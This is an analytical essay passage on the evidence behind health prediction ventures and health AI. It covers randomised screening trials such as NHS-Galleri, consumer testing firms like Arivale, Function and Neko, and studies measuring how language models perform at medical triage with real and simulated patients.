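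Genetic risk reports did better when a doctor could respond with a prescription. Kullo, Jouni and colleagues (2016), in *Incorporating a Genetic Risk Score Into Coronary Heart Disease Risk Estimates*, gave 203 people at intermediate risk of heart disease either a standard risk estimate or one that also used their genes. After six months, LDL cholesterol averaged 96.5 mg/dL in the genetic group and 105.9 in the standard group. The groups did not differ in diet or exercise, but 39% of the genetic group had started a statin, compared with 22% of the standard group. The trial was far too small to show whether anyone avoided a heart attack.

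Workplace wellness programmes combine health information with coaching, much as Arivale did. *Effect of a Workplace Wellness Program on Employee Health and Economic Outcomes* (Song and Baicker, 2019) reports a trial with nearly 33,000 employees of an American warehouse retailer, which ran the programme at 20 randomly chosen sites and not at the other 140. After 18 months, employees at the 20 sites were about 8 percentage points more likely to say they exercised regularly and about 14 points more likely to say they were managing their weight. But the programme had no significant effect on weight, blood pressure, cholesterol, medical spending or absence from work. Weight and blood pressure can change within 18 months, though that is too short to measure an effect on heart attacks.

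*What Do Workplace Wellness Programs Do?* (Jones, Molitor and Reif, 2019) reports an experiment that randomly offered a wellness programme to some of 4,834 university employees. Those who took part already had lower medical bills and healthier habits in the year before it began. Comparing participants with non-participants would therefore have made the programme appear to save money, but the randomised comparison found no savings. Arivale's results could also reflect existing differences between people who join such programmes and people who don't.

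A Danish trial came closer to what the prediction companies proposed, because it started with a forecast for each person. Jørgensen, Jacobsen and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of screening and lifestyle counselling on incidence of ischaemic heart disease*, followed 59,616 people aged 30 to 60. They invited 11,629 of them, chosen at random, to have their risk of heart disease estimated and receive tailored counselling over five years. After ten years, the invited group had as much heart disease and as many strokes and deaths as everyone else. Only about half of those invited came, which would have diluted any benefit, but a real health service would also face low attendance.

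### The NHS-Galleri trial

GRAIL, a spin-off from the sequencing-machine maker Illumina, raised well over $1 billion in the second half of the 2010s to develop a blood test called Galleri. Tumours shed DNA fragments into the blood, and the chemical tags on that DNA, called methyl groups, form different patterns in cancer cells than in healthy ones. GRAIL trained software to recognize the cancer patterns and predict which organ they came from. Galleri therefore detects existing cancer rather than forecasting long-term risk, but GRAIL sells it to people who feel well.

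Unlike almost all of the other companies, GRAIL paid for a large randomised trial, which ran within England's National Health Service. *Impact of Multi-Cancer Early Detection Test on Late-Stage Cancer Diagnosis* (Sasieni, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) describes its design. The team invited about 1.5 million people aged 50 to 77, took blood from volunteers at up to three yearly visits, and randomly assigned each volunteer to one of two groups. The laboratory tested one group's blood with Galleri and stored the other's. People with a positive result went to the health service's urgent cancer clinics, and everyone kept their usual care and screening.

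Published enrolment figures differ slightly. According to Sasieni and colleagues, 142,826 people consented, and 142,250 of them gave a first blood sample and entered one of the two groups. The ASCO Post's conference report *Annual Galleri Screening Reduced Stage IV Cancer Diagnoses but Missed Primary Endpoint* gives 142,942, which matches neither figure. The results concern the 142,250 people who entered a group, with 71,122 in the tested group and 71,128 in the control group.

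*Performance of a multi-cancer early detection test* (Neal, Dolly and colleagues, 2026) analysed 197,146 tests from the three rounds. Specificity was 99.55%, meaning that fewer than 1 in 200 tests of people without cancer came back positive. Of the 1,801 positive results, 937 (52%) led to a cancer diagnosis within a year. In an earlier American study of Galleri, described in *The Terminator*, only 35 of 92 positive results (38%) did. The software's first prediction of the organ was right for 87% of the cancers it detected.

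The test also missed more than two-thirds of cancers. Another 2,114 people were diagnosed with cancer within a year of a negative result, which puts sensitivity at 31%. In every 1,000 tests, roughly five gave a correct warning, four gave a false alarm and eleven gave a false negative. The trial did not send out negative results, but a paying customer would see one and could be falsely reassured. About two-thirds of the missed cancers were at stage I or II, when a tumour is still small or has spread only nearby, compared with 39% of the cancers that Galleri caught. Aggressive tumours shed more DNA, so the test tends to find cancers that leave less room for an earlier diagnosis.

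Some of the false alarms seem to have been warnings that came too early for doctors to use. Of the 303 people with a false positive in the first round, 54 were diagnosed with cancer in the next two years, and for 44 of them the cancer was in an organ that Galleri had predicted.

The trial's primary endpoint was the rate of stage III and IV diagnoses across 12 cancers that together cause more than 60% of cancer deaths. At stage III the tumour has grown into nearby tissue, and at stage IV it has spread to distant organs. When planning the trial, the team expected testing to reduce this rate by about 20%. Instead, 706 people in the tested group had such a diagnosis, compared with 688 in the control group. The ratio of the two rates was 1.03, with a margin of error from 0.92 to 1.14, so the result is compatible with a reduction of at most 8%.

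The table breaks down the diagnoses by stage. Its totals differ by a few diagnoses from the endpoint totals, which include only each person's first qualifying diagnosis.

| Cancers of the 12 types | Tested group | Control group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage I or II | 647 | 559 | +88 |
| Stage III | 360 | 287 | +73 |
| Stage IV | 341 | 394 | −53 |
| All, including those with no recorded stage | 1,421 | 1,298 | +123 |

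If Galleri's only effect had been to move 53 people from stage IV to stage III, both groups would have the same total number of cancers. The tested group's extra cancers must be ones that the control group will discover later or would never have discovered (overdiagnosis). Sasieni and colleagues say they cannot yet tell which. They think overdiagnosis is unlikely, because people with positive results in earlier studies survived about as long as average patients with the same cancer. That is weak evidence, since those studies compared healthy people with patients who had already been diagnosed, mostly without Galleri.

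No participant had a serious adverse event that the team linked to the trial. Related adverse events affected 0.52% of the tested group and 0.45% of the control group, and most of the excess was anxiety after a positive result. But the team did not systematically track scans, biopsies and their complications after patients entered the clinics, so the harm to patients from the 864 false alarms is still largely unknown. People outside the trial may have been harmed too. According to epocrates, a reference service for doctors, a study compared English regions that took part with those that did not, and found that patients referred for suspected cancer in the participating regions waited somewhat longer to learn whether they had it. The regions may have differed in other ways, however.

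### The dispute over stage IV

Supporters of Galleri emphasize the fall in stage IV diagnoses. Over the whole trial, the rate was 14% lower in the tested group, with a margin of error from 26% lower to no difference. That is 55 fewer people under the endpoint's definition, or about one for every 1,300 people tested yearly for three years. Charles Swanton, one of the trial's leaders, said on the NHS-Galleri website that the trial showed "a greater than 20% reduction in stage 4 cancers". This is true only of the second and third rounds, when the rates were 22% and 26% lower. In the first round, the difference was 9%.

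Swanton's colleagues have a reasonable argument for looking at the later rounds. The first test finds cancers that have been growing unnoticed for years, many of them already at stage III, whereas later rounds show what an established screening programme would find. The excess of late-stage cancer came from the first round, where the rate was 19% higher in the tested group. By the third round it was 12% lower, although that could be chance. NHS England's *An update on the ongoing NHS-Galleri trial* had already warned in 2024 that many successful screening trials showed no shift in stage at first. It also said that the first year's data were not compelling enough to start a large pilot programme. Foster, in *What the NHS-Galleri trial really tells us about multi-cancer early detection*, argues that a missed primary endpoint means less in screening than in a drug trial.

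The main objection is that a trial with many outcomes will usually produce a favourable one somewhere. To guard against this, the team had agreed to test its outcomes in a fixed order and stop at the first failure. The first, the primary endpoint, failed, so the stage IV result is only descriptive. Richard Houlston, a cancer geneticist in London, said in *Galleri blood test ‘feasible at scale’ on NHS, say experts* (STV News) that the researchers had presented their findings "far more positively than the overall results justify". One trial leader's university announced the results under the headline *Screening with a multi-cancer blood test reduced the most advanced cancers*, which leaves out the missed endpoint.

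Even a real fall in stage IV cancer might not save lives. The best reason for caution is a British trial of ovarian cancer screening in about 200,000 women, reported in *Ovarian cancer population screening and mortality after long-term follow-up* (Menon, Gentry-Maharaj and colleagues, 2021). The group that had yearly blood tests, with ultrasound scans when needed, had about 25% fewer stage IV diagnoses than the unscreened group and almost 50% more stage I diagnoses. Yet after about 16 years, 0.6% of the women in each group had died of the disease. Ovarian cancer is only one of Galleri's 12 cancer types, and treatment has improved since the trial, so this result does not settle whether Galleri would save lives. It does show that fewer stage IV diagnoses are not proof of fewer deaths.

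GRAIL claimed more in its publicity than the trial showed. GRAIL's *FDA Panel Backs Galleri Multi-Cancer Early Detection Test* (2026) says that in clinical studies the test found four to seven times more cancers "than standard of care alone". In the NHS trial, screening of any kind did find four times as many cancers in the tested group (1,173) as in the control group (290). But doctors found most of the control group's cancers without screening. In total, 3,637 people in the tested group and 3,400 in the control group were diagnosed with cancer, a difference of 7%.

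In September 2026, advisers to the US Food and Drug Administration voted 10 to 0 that Galleri is safe, 6 to 4 that it is effective, and 7 to 2, with one abstention, that its benefits outweigh its risks. The agency does not have to follow their advice. An editorial published with the trial results gave "an unambiguous 'no'" on whether the test is ready for population-wide screening (quoted in Levin-Scherz, 2026, *Grail multicancer early detection test did not significantly reduce Stage III*). Anthony Letai, director of the US National Cancer Institute, said in The Cancer Letter (*Letai*, 2026), "Projecting sub-ideal tests across a large population can cause harm".

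The two sides are partly answering different questions. A regulator can approve a test that finds cancer safely and leave the choice to doctors and patients, while a health service needs to know that offering it to millions will do more good than harm. GRAIL accepted the stricter standard for health systems before the results came out, writing in *The NHS-Galleri trial* that adoption requires evidence that the test "improves outcomes across a population". The trial has not yet provided that evidence. The team plans to add 12 months of data and compare cancer deaths three and six years after the last visits, in about 2027 and 2030. But it did not design the trial to be large enough to detect a difference in deaths, so the answer may remain uncertain even then.

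### Where a warning did help

Detecting lung cancer earlier can save lives. De Koning, van der Aalst and colleagues (2020), in *Reduced Lung-Cancer Mortality with Volume CT Screening in a Randomized Trial*, studied 13,195 men, nearly all current or former heavy smokers, and offered half of them four scans over five and a half years. After ten years, the rate of death from lung cancer was 24% lower in the group offered scans, at 2.5 per 1,000 men a year compared with 3.3. The trial found no difference in deaths from all causes, but lung cancer was too small a share of them for it to detect one.

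Screening works even better when doctors can remove the danger during the examination. *Long-term effects of once-only flexible sigmoidoscopy screening* (Wooldrage, Robbins and colleagues, 2024) reports on about 170,000 British people aged 55 to 64 at the start of the study. Doctors offered some of them a single camera examination of the lower bowel and removed any small growths they found, since some of these turn into cancer. Twenty-one years later, new cases of bowel cancer and deaths from it were both about a quarter lower in the invited group. Because new cases fell too, lead time and overdiagnosis cannot explain the result.

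Each trial looked for one disease in people with a fairly high risk of it, and surgeons had an effective treatment for what the tests found. Galleri looks for dozens of cancers, and some of them, such as pancreatic cancer, are hard to cure even when doctors find them early. An average across all of them could hide a benefit for a few types. Sasieni and colleagues had too few cases to check each type separately.

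The best case for forecasting illness comes from the Diabetes Prevention Program, the American trial with which Arivale's researchers compared their results. *Reduction in the Incidence of Type 2 Diabetes with Lifestyle Intervention or Metformin* (Knowler, Barrett-Connor and colleagues, 2002) reports on the trial's 3,234 participants, who were overweight and had blood sugar that was high but below the level for diabetes. Of every 100 people given a placebo, 11 developed diabetes each year. The drug metformin reduced this to about 8, and intensive coaching on diet and exercise to about 5.

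The forecast in that trial used weight and an ordinary blood sugar test, with no genome or gut bacteria data. It was good enough because it identified people with a one-in-nine chance of developing diabetes within a year, and the programme then gave them 16 individual lessons with targets for weight loss and exercise. Arivale offered similar coaching to anyone who would pay, and most of its members had normal blood sugar when they joined.

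## Whether cost, timing and politics explain the failures

Companies that didn't face these obstacles are the best test of the founders' explanation. IBM had far more money and data than any of the start-ups, two famous cancer hospitals as partners, and no regulator demanding a trial. It could have fixed much of what Andrew Norden complained about for a tiny fraction of the $3.6 billion it spent on Merge and Truven. He wanted more training cases and closer agreement with national guidelines, which would mostly have required doctors' time. A rigorous study would also have been cheap by IBM's standards. Arvind Krishna blames a lack of experience in selling to doctors, which could explain weak sales but not why Norden advised against such a study.

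iCarbonX did run into politics when the US government forced it to sell PatientsLikeMe, which cost it a network of half a million patients. But it kept its laboratories, its home market and a town of about a million people in which to screen healthy residents. If politics had been the main obstacle, the company's work in China should have produced a forecast that outsiders could check. By Wang Jun's own account, what it produced there was a very cheap blood test. American partners might have sped up the forecasting, but iCarbonX did not need them to publish an accuracy figure for Dongtai.

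### Cheaper tests did bring customers

As a forecast about the market, Clayton Lewis's view that Arivale came about a decade too early has held up well.

| Company | Price | What the customer gets |
|---|---|---|
| Arivale, at launch in 2015 | $3,500 a year | Genome, blood and gut bacteria tests, monthly call with a coach |
| Arivale, after its price cut | $1,188 a year | Much the same |
| Function Health, 2026 | $365 a year | More than 160 lab tests |
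| Superpower, 2026 | $199 | Over 100 lab tests |
| Neko Health, 2026 | $499 a visit in the US, £299 in the UK | Skin and heart scans, blood tests, talk with a clinician |
| Human Longevity, 2026 | $599 once | Genome |

In 2026, a customer could buy a year of Function's tests and genome sequencing from Human Longevity for $964. Together they cover most of the data Arivale collected, apart from gut bacteria, for just over a quarter of Arivale's launch price. Arivale's coaching is harder to replace, and Function relies on outside clinicians and software instead. *Function Health Launches Personalized Action Plans, In-Network Specialist Booking, SuppCo Integration* (Pennic, 2026) reports that members now get individual action plans from the company's AI laboratory.

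Rehfeldt (2026), in *Function Lands Another $450M, CEO Says More Acquisitions Are Possible*, puts Function's membership at over 500,000 since its 2023 launch, compared with about 5,000 at Arivale. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Function Health lands $300M, rolls out 'medical intelligence' AI model*, investors put in $298 million at a $2.5 billion valuation, on top of an earlier $53 million. Together, these investments equal about $700 per member, against roughly $10,000 at Arivale.

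Neko Health, a body-scanning company that the Spotify founder Daniel Ek started with Hjalmar Nilsonne, raised $700 million in July 2026 at a valuation of nearly $7 billion. Ek boasted in Dina (2026), *Neko Health raises $700M and heads to New York*, that "hundreds of thousands of people line up in a queue" for it in countries with free healthcare. So Lewis was wrong to doubt that many people would pay for future benefits. Bob Nelsen, whose firm Arch had backed Arivale, was closer to right when he told BioCentury the day after Arivale closed that consumer wellness would be big for whoever found the right business model (*Arch to continue investing in science-driven consumer wellness even as Arivale folds*, 2019).

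It is too soon to say that Function has found it. In July 2026 it raised another $450 million from the investment firm General Catalyst, which Fitt Insider (2026) reports will be used to win customers faster. The cost of winning customers was one of the two causes of Arivale's failure. Demand can also fade. *The rise of commodity care* (Neczypor, 2025), a critical editorial on these companies, notes that commercial full-body CT scanning centres became prominent in the 1990s and had declined by the mid-2000s.

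### What the new companies can show

Function's pitch resembles those made in 2015. Its co-founder Mark Hyman said in Michigan Public's *You can order your own blood work now* (2026) that with early and repeated testing "you can create predictive models of where you are headed". The company announced the research meant to build such models only in August 2026. *Function Partners with NYU Grossman School of Medicine* (Pennic, 2026) lists the research targets as early cancer, cognitive decline, and heart and metabolic disease. Function now has the hundreds of thousands of customers that Arivale lacked, so its research could succeed where Arivale's could not. But 500,000 people bought memberships before the models existed, so those sales are not evidence of how well the models will work.

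Some of Function Health's advertising is as loose as its predecessors'. The company sells GRAIL's Galleri blood test as an extra that can detect cancer signals "as early as Stage 1". That is literally true, but most of the cancers that Galleri missed in the NHS trial were at stage I or II. In October 2026, under the headline *They Came for the MrBeast Prize* (2026), the company promoted the changed lab results of contestants who had come for a prize from the YouTube star MrBeast, though such contestants are a poor guide to what ordinary members will do.

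Neko has published much more. Neko Health (2026) reports on 80,858 members, of whom 9,138 had come back for at least a second scan. The returning members' blood pressure, cholesterol, HbA1c, weight and grip strength all improved on average. Their "heart age", the age at which a typical healthy person would have the same risk of a heart attack or stroke, rose by only about nine months in a year.

Neko acknowledges that it had no control group, but is confident the changes are not regression to the mean, because the whole group improved and not only those who started high. That is a good argument, and it also made Arivale's HbA1c result more believable, but it leaves other explanations open. People who have put on weight may be less keen to book again. Blood pressure also tends to read high when someone is nervous, and most people are calmer at their second visit, which would lower readings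 across the whole group. Some of the changes come from the equipment. Neko corrected its HbA1c and HDL cholesterol readings for a change by the manufacturer, and thinks a later rise in grip strength came from measuring it differently. Among the 1,754 members with three scans, HbA1c was broadly unchanged after two years.

Neko's defence also fails for one of its most striking claims, that members improved mostly without drugs. Neko looked at 809 members with high blood pressure who were not on treatment. Among those who did not start medication, systolic pressure, the higher of the two readings, fell by an average of 9.6 mmHg by the next scan, and 59% were back in the healthy range. But Neko selected these members because they had a high reading, so their next reading would tend to be lower through regression to the mean. Members who started medication were selected the same way, so some of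 their 15.0 mmHg fall is probably noise as well.

Heart age is the only forecast in Neko's report, and it comes from QRISK3, a formula that British doctors already use. QRISK3 uses facts such as age, smoking, weight, blood pressure and cholesterol, and doesn't require Neko's lasers or thermal cameras. Move the Needle's *Body scans* (2026) points out that people in England aged 40 to 74 should get a free check every five years that covers much of the same ground.

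The rest of Neko's evidence concerns detection. In 2025 it scanned 8,668 Swedish members and made 1,736 referrals. Doctors had recorded an outcome for 65% of these, and 606 had led to a finding that needed action. The other 520 or so completed referrals found nothing to act on. About 1% of members had something severe, and two-thirds of those cases were melanomas, including very early ones that had not spread below the surface of the skin. Some of the severe findings clearly mattered. One 66-year-old had a failing heart valve, and he recalls his surgeon saying it would have stopped working within eight months.

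Nobody yet knows whether Neko's members as a group live longer or stay healthier. Move the Needle describes a study, mostly by Neko employees, in which the company's laser timed one phase of the heartbeat about as well as an ultrasound scan in 238 people. This is the lowest level of evidence for the laser. The article also cites a 2019 review of 11 trials of general health checks, with 233,298 participants, that found little or no effect on deaths. Those trials did not include Neko's equipment, but much of what Neko finds is high blood pressure and high cholesterol, which ordinary checks also look for.

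Cheaper tests have therefore removed the obstacle that Lewis named, and the business has grown as he expected. But good forecasts have not followed so far, which counts against the idea that price held them back.

### Health AI companies that grew

Charles Taylor, an engineer then at Stanford, co-founded HeartFlow in 2007. Its software builds a 3D model of a patient's heart arteries from a CT scan and simulates blood flow through them to estimate how much the pressure drops across each narrowing. The estimate helps a cardiologist decide whether to open the artery or treat the patient with drugs. Doctors can check it by passing a thin wire with a pressure sensor into the artery, so HeartFlow could learn within days whether an estimate was right.

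Richards calls this model a "digital twin" in *HeartFlow's AI-powered medical technology debuts on Nasdaq*, which is close to what Wang promised every customer. But HeartFlow models only a few arteries, while Wang wanted to model the whole person. Taylor could use the known laws of fluid flow instead of learning how an artery responds from data on millions of people, but nobody has comparable equations for how a person responds to a diet.

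HeartFlow charges per use, according to Radiology Business' *Imaging AI vendor earns nationwide UnitedHealthcare coverage*, and insurers cover its newer product, which measures fatty deposits in the arteries, for about 82% of insured Americans. Its revenue rose 57% from a year earlier to $72.9 million in the third quarter of 2026 (Wallace, 2026, *What Heartflow (HTFL) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call*).

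Insurers usually want evidence before they pay, so they act as an outside check that Arivale's customers could not provide. HeartFlow now reports results on patients' health, though some are weaker than they sound. In a registry of more than 6,000 patients, those whose doctors used the newer product had 34% fewer heart attacks and similar events within a year than matched patients who had only the CT scan. Researchers match patients using their records, which don't show how careful their doctors are. The product's most obvious benefit was that 50% of patients reached their cholesterol target within 90 days, compared with 35% of the others. That difference seems too small to prevent a third of these events so quickly. A randomised trial gives firmer support for using HeartFlow's scans to plan artery repairs. This led to about as many failures after a year as planning with an ultrasound probe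 inside the artery, and procedures were 27% shorter.

Viz.ai and Tempus are useful comparisons, though the public evidence on them is thinner. Viz.ai started with software that checks the brain scans of possible stroke patients for blocked arteries and alerts a specialist who can remove the clot. It was still expanding in 2026. Gleeson (2026), in *HLTH 2026*, reports that it was moving into rural hospitals, and *Viz.ai Expands into Neurodegenerative Disease with Cortechs.ai Collaboration* (2026) reports a move into brain diseases such as multiple sclerosis. Tempus sequences patients' tumours to help doctors choose drugs. It started in 2015, the same year as Arivale and iCarbonX. HIT Consultant reports that Tempus is buying Personalis, a cancer-testing company, for $1.5 billion.

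| Company | Task | Time needed to check the answer | What follows from it | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HeartFlow | Estimate blood flow past a narrowing | Days | Open the artery or prescribe drugs | Mainly insurers |
| Viz.ai | Spot a blocked artery in a brain scan | Hours | Call in a specialist | Hospitals |
| Tempus | Read the genes of a known tumour | Weeks | Choose a drug or a trial | Insurers and drug companies |
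| Watson for Oncology | Rank treatments for a known cancer | Years | Choose a treatment | Hospitals |
| Arivale | Keep healthy people from falling ill | Years | Change diet and habits | Customers |
| iCarbonX | Forecast a healthy person's illnesses | Years | Change diet and habits | Mostly investors |

The two halves of the table differ most clearly in how long it takes to check an answer. Watson had a clear use and paying customers, but its makers had no quick way to find out that its advice was bad. Having a payer isn't enough either, since Babylon lost money on every British patient even though the NHS paid it.

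Tempus fits the pattern least well. It collects data as ambitiously as Human Longevity did and also planned to earn money from drug companies. But its tests are for people who already have cancer, and doctors can use the results straight away.

HeartFlow's history also partly supports the founders' argument. Taylor's group won its first large grant in 2002, US regulators cleared the product in 2014, and the company has raised over $1.2 billion. It was still losing money in late 2026 and expects to stop using up cash by mid-2028. Arivale's four years and $50 million were very little by comparison, and a patient investor might have funded it until tests became cheaper. But HeartFlow could check its product against wire measurements in the meantime.

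### How unusual the failures were

Venture investors expect many of their companies to disappoint and rely on a few large successes, so some failures in health prediction need no special explanation. Walker (2025), in *Many 2021 Unicorns Were Wildly Overvalued What Happens Next*, reports on heavily funded companies using data from Carta, which manages share records for start-ups. At the end of 2021, Carta had 616 American companies worth at least $1 billion in its records. By February 2025, it knew that 14 of them, or 2%, had shut down, which it thinks is an undercount. Another 78 had been sold or listed on a stock market. Of the 150 others that had raised more money, 67 did so at a lower valuation.

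iCarbonX, Human Longevity, 23andMe and Babylon all passed $1 billion. Two of the four became insolvent and Human Longevity lost about 80% of its value, which looks far worse than 2%. But Carta's figure covers only about three years. It would also have missed both insolvencies, because 23andMe and Babylon listed on the stock market during 2021. In a count like Carta's, a listing is an exit, even if the company goes bankrupt later.

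A bigger problem with the comparison is that these companies are well known partly because they disappointed, so their failure rate is almost no guide to that of health prediction companies in general. Studying only failures can also suggest the wrong causes. Suppose 100 companies raise money for health prediction, 80 make extravagant promises, and 20 fail, including 16 of those 80. A historian who looked only at the failures would find that 80% of them overpromised and might blame that. But the failure rate is 20% both for companies that made extravagant promises (16 of 80) and for those that didn't (4 of 20), so the promises made no difference.

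The comparison with HeartFlow, Viz.ai and Tempus has the opposite bias, because it includes only companies that grew. Plenty of companies with a narrow task and results that could be checked quickly have probably failed unreported. A fair test would list every health AI company that raised, say, at least $20 million between 2010 and 2016, have someone who doesn't know the outcomes score each one on the table's features, and only then look up the outcomes. John Ioannidis and his colleagues came closer to this than most when they chose their 47 healthcare companies by valuation, but they counted citations and did not check whether the products worked.

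## How today's health AI performs with real patients and users

General chatbots now answer health questions for far more people than any venture of the 2010s reached. On 7 January 2026, OpenAI announced a separate section of ChatGPT for health, where users can connect their medical records and data from apps such as Apple Health and Function, the blood-testing company (*Introducing ChatGPT Health*, 2026). The company estimated that over 230 million people a week were already asking ChatGPT about health and wellness. In July 2026 it opened the section to American adults (*Launching Health in ChatGPT*, 2026). ChatGPT runs on a large language model, which learns from huge amounts of text how to reply to users' messages.

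OpenAI promises much less than Wang Jun did. It describes the product as "designed to support, not replace, medical care" and says it is not for diagnosis or treatment. The uses it lists include making sense of test results, preparing for appointments and comparing insurance plans. But someone who asks it whether a chest pain can wait until Monday is still asking for triage. Researchers can check such advice against doctors' judgement without waiting years, and several teams have done so.

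### The Oxford experiment

A model that can produce the right answer may still fail to help the person asking. Bean, Payne and colleagues showed this in a randomised study, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, published in February 2026. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios that people might face at home, such as a student's sudden, severe headache. Between August and October 2024, 1,298 adults in the UK each worked through one or two scenarios, listing the conditions that might explain the symptoms and choosing what to do on a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned most of them to consult GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and the rest to use whatever they normally would, which was mostly an internet search or their own knowledge.

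When the researchers gave the scenarios straight to the models, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. They chose the right action about as often as the control group but were clearly worse at naming a relevant condition. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high, so if a third of the people using a model succeeded, about 47% of the control group would have.

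The researchers searched the conversations to find where the right answer got lost.

| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the whole scenario | Mentioned one while talking to a participant | Participant's final answer included one |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | Under 34.5% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | Under 34.5% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | Under 34.5% |

The first loss happened because participants left out information. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the first message contained only part of the necessary information. Seven of those 16 participants mentioned more symptoms later. A doctor would have asked for the rest, since patients often do not know which symptoms matter.

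The second loss happened because the right suggestion usually came with wrong ones. The models suggested an average of 2.21 possible conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants' final lists averaged 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, so they did little better than picking at random from the models' suggestions. The models were also inconsistent. Two participants described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but one was told to lie down in a dark room and the other was correctly told to seek emergency care.

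The usual tests would not have revealed these problems to a developer. Bean and colleagues gave the models medical exam questions about the same conditions, and the models sometimes scored above 80% where participants scored below 20%. Babylon's exam result was weak evidence about patients for the same reason. Bean and colleagues also had a language model play the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, but their scores did not predict which scenarios real people would get wrong.

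Impressive results still often come from simulations. International Business Times UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (2026) reports that, in a peer-reviewed study of simulated cases, a Microsoft system diagnosed more accurately than generalist doctors and ordered tests with a lower estimated cost. This is good evidence about the system's reasoning, but simulated cases seldom include symptoms that a patient forgets to mention or describes badly.

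Participants in the Oxford study earned £2.25 for reading about a headache they did not have, whereas a real patient can notice new symptoms and has more reason to take care. The control group worked under the same conditions, so this weakens the absolute figures more than the comparison between groups. The models are also more than two years old, and Bean and colleagues call their results a lower bound for newer ones. But more medical knowledge could hardly have helped participants name conditions, because the models alone already managed this about 95% of the time. A newer model would instead have to ask better questions and give clearer answers. It has more room to improve at choosing what action to take, which the models alone got right only 56% of the time.

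### Mount Sinai's triage test

In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai in New York tested OpenAI's product two days after its launch. They wrote 30 medical situations in two versions, one with test results and one with only symptoms and history. Three doctors agreed on how urgent each of the 60 scenarios was: stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see one within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now. The team ran every scenario 16 times, varying the patient's race and gender, whether someone played down the symptoms, and whether the patient had trouble getting care, for a total of 960 runs between 9 and 11 January 2026. The study log lists the underlying model as a small version of GPT-5.

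ChatGPT Health rated 52% of the emergencies too low, and it told people to see a doctor in 65% of the runs where staying at home was correct. When someone played down the symptoms, its ratings of borderline cases shifted in 13% of runs, compared with 3% when no one did.

The 52% is 33 of 64 answers about only two conditions, a worsening asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. The team separately tested four classic emergencies (stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta), and ChatGPT Health got all 128 answers right. With those included, it missed 33 of 192 emergencies, or 17%. The lower figure is not necessarily fairer, because few people need a chatbot to tell them that sudden paralysis is urgent. Neither figure measures how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies in general.

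The team also tested whether a notice about the American suicide crisis line appeared in seven scenarios about suicidal thoughts. It appeared in 41 of 224 answers. In Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), the senior researcher Girish Nadkarni called the alerts "inverted relative to clinical risk". "Erratic" is a safer description, since a single lower-risk scenario produced 23 of the 41 notices and four scenarios produced none. In one high-risk scenario, the notice appeared all 16 times when the message contained only symptoms and history, but never when it also included laboratory results and vital signs.

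The study's prompt required ChatGPT Health to rely only on the message and to pick one of four letters, even if it would normally ask a question first. OpenAI told Pulse, a magazine for British GPs, that the study did not reflect how people typically use the product, and that the company continually updates the model.

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested that objection in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. The team includes Enrico Coiera, the critic of Babylon's chatbot, so it does not habitually excuse such products. They ran a standard version of the 60 scenarios through six newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. With Mount Sinai's exact prompt, the models underrated the urgency of the asthma and ketoacidosis cases in 17% of their answers. When the researchers rewrote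 the cases in a patient's words and let the models answer freely, the figure was 50%. When the models had to answer the same rewritten cases with a single letter, it was 21%.

The 50% is less alarming than it looks, because every low rating was for care within 24 to 48 hours and the advice itself was usually more urgent than that. For the ketoacidosis patient without test results, the typical advice was to check glucose and ketones now, be seen today, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient could not check. The researchers had two of the six models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, turn each such plan into a single letter rating. In 60% of the free answers, the advice to seek more urgent care depended on something the patient had yet to check or report, and 37% included a direct question. The test ended after one message, so nobody replied.

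In March 2026, Fraile Navarro and colleagues first posted a broader claim, that natural conversation largely fixes the models' triage problems. When they repeated the test on Mount Sinai's own cases, 78.7% of free answers overall were in the acceptable range, compared with 81.8% for the original prompt. They withdrew the general claim and narrowed their title.

Their figures also count against OpenAI's defence. The table shows how often each emergency got too low a rating under Mount Sinai's original prompt.

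| Emergency | ChatGPT Health, January 2026 | Six newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack, with test results | 13 of 16 | 0 of 12 |
| Asthma attack, symptoms only | 15 of 16 | 8 of 12 |
| Ketoacidosis, with test results | 5 of 16 | 0 of 12 |
| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 0 of 16 | 0 of 12 |
| Four classic emergencies | 0 of 128 | Not tested |

The newer models were tested only on the standard version of each case, while ChatGPT Health was tested on all 16 variations, so their results are not strictly comparable. But the newer models sent the asthma patient with test results to the emergency department every time, using the same restrictive format in which ChatGPT Health usually failed, so the format cannot explain that failure. The cause is probably a weaker underlying model, in which case an update could fix it. The asthma case without test results is more doubtful, because a doctor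 who reviewed the answers for Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not think an immediate trip to the emergency department was the only defensible advice.

Neither team tested real conversations. OpenAI could do this by asking its consenting users what happened after they followed the advice.

### Penda Health's two studies

Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, uses a language model to check its clinicians' work. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have about three years of medical training. The tool, AI Consult, runs in the background as an officer fills in the patient's record. It shows green if it finds no problem, yellow for a moderate concern, and red for a serious one, which the officer must acknowledge before continuing. Both studies used GPT-4o, which Penda chose partly because it was fast.

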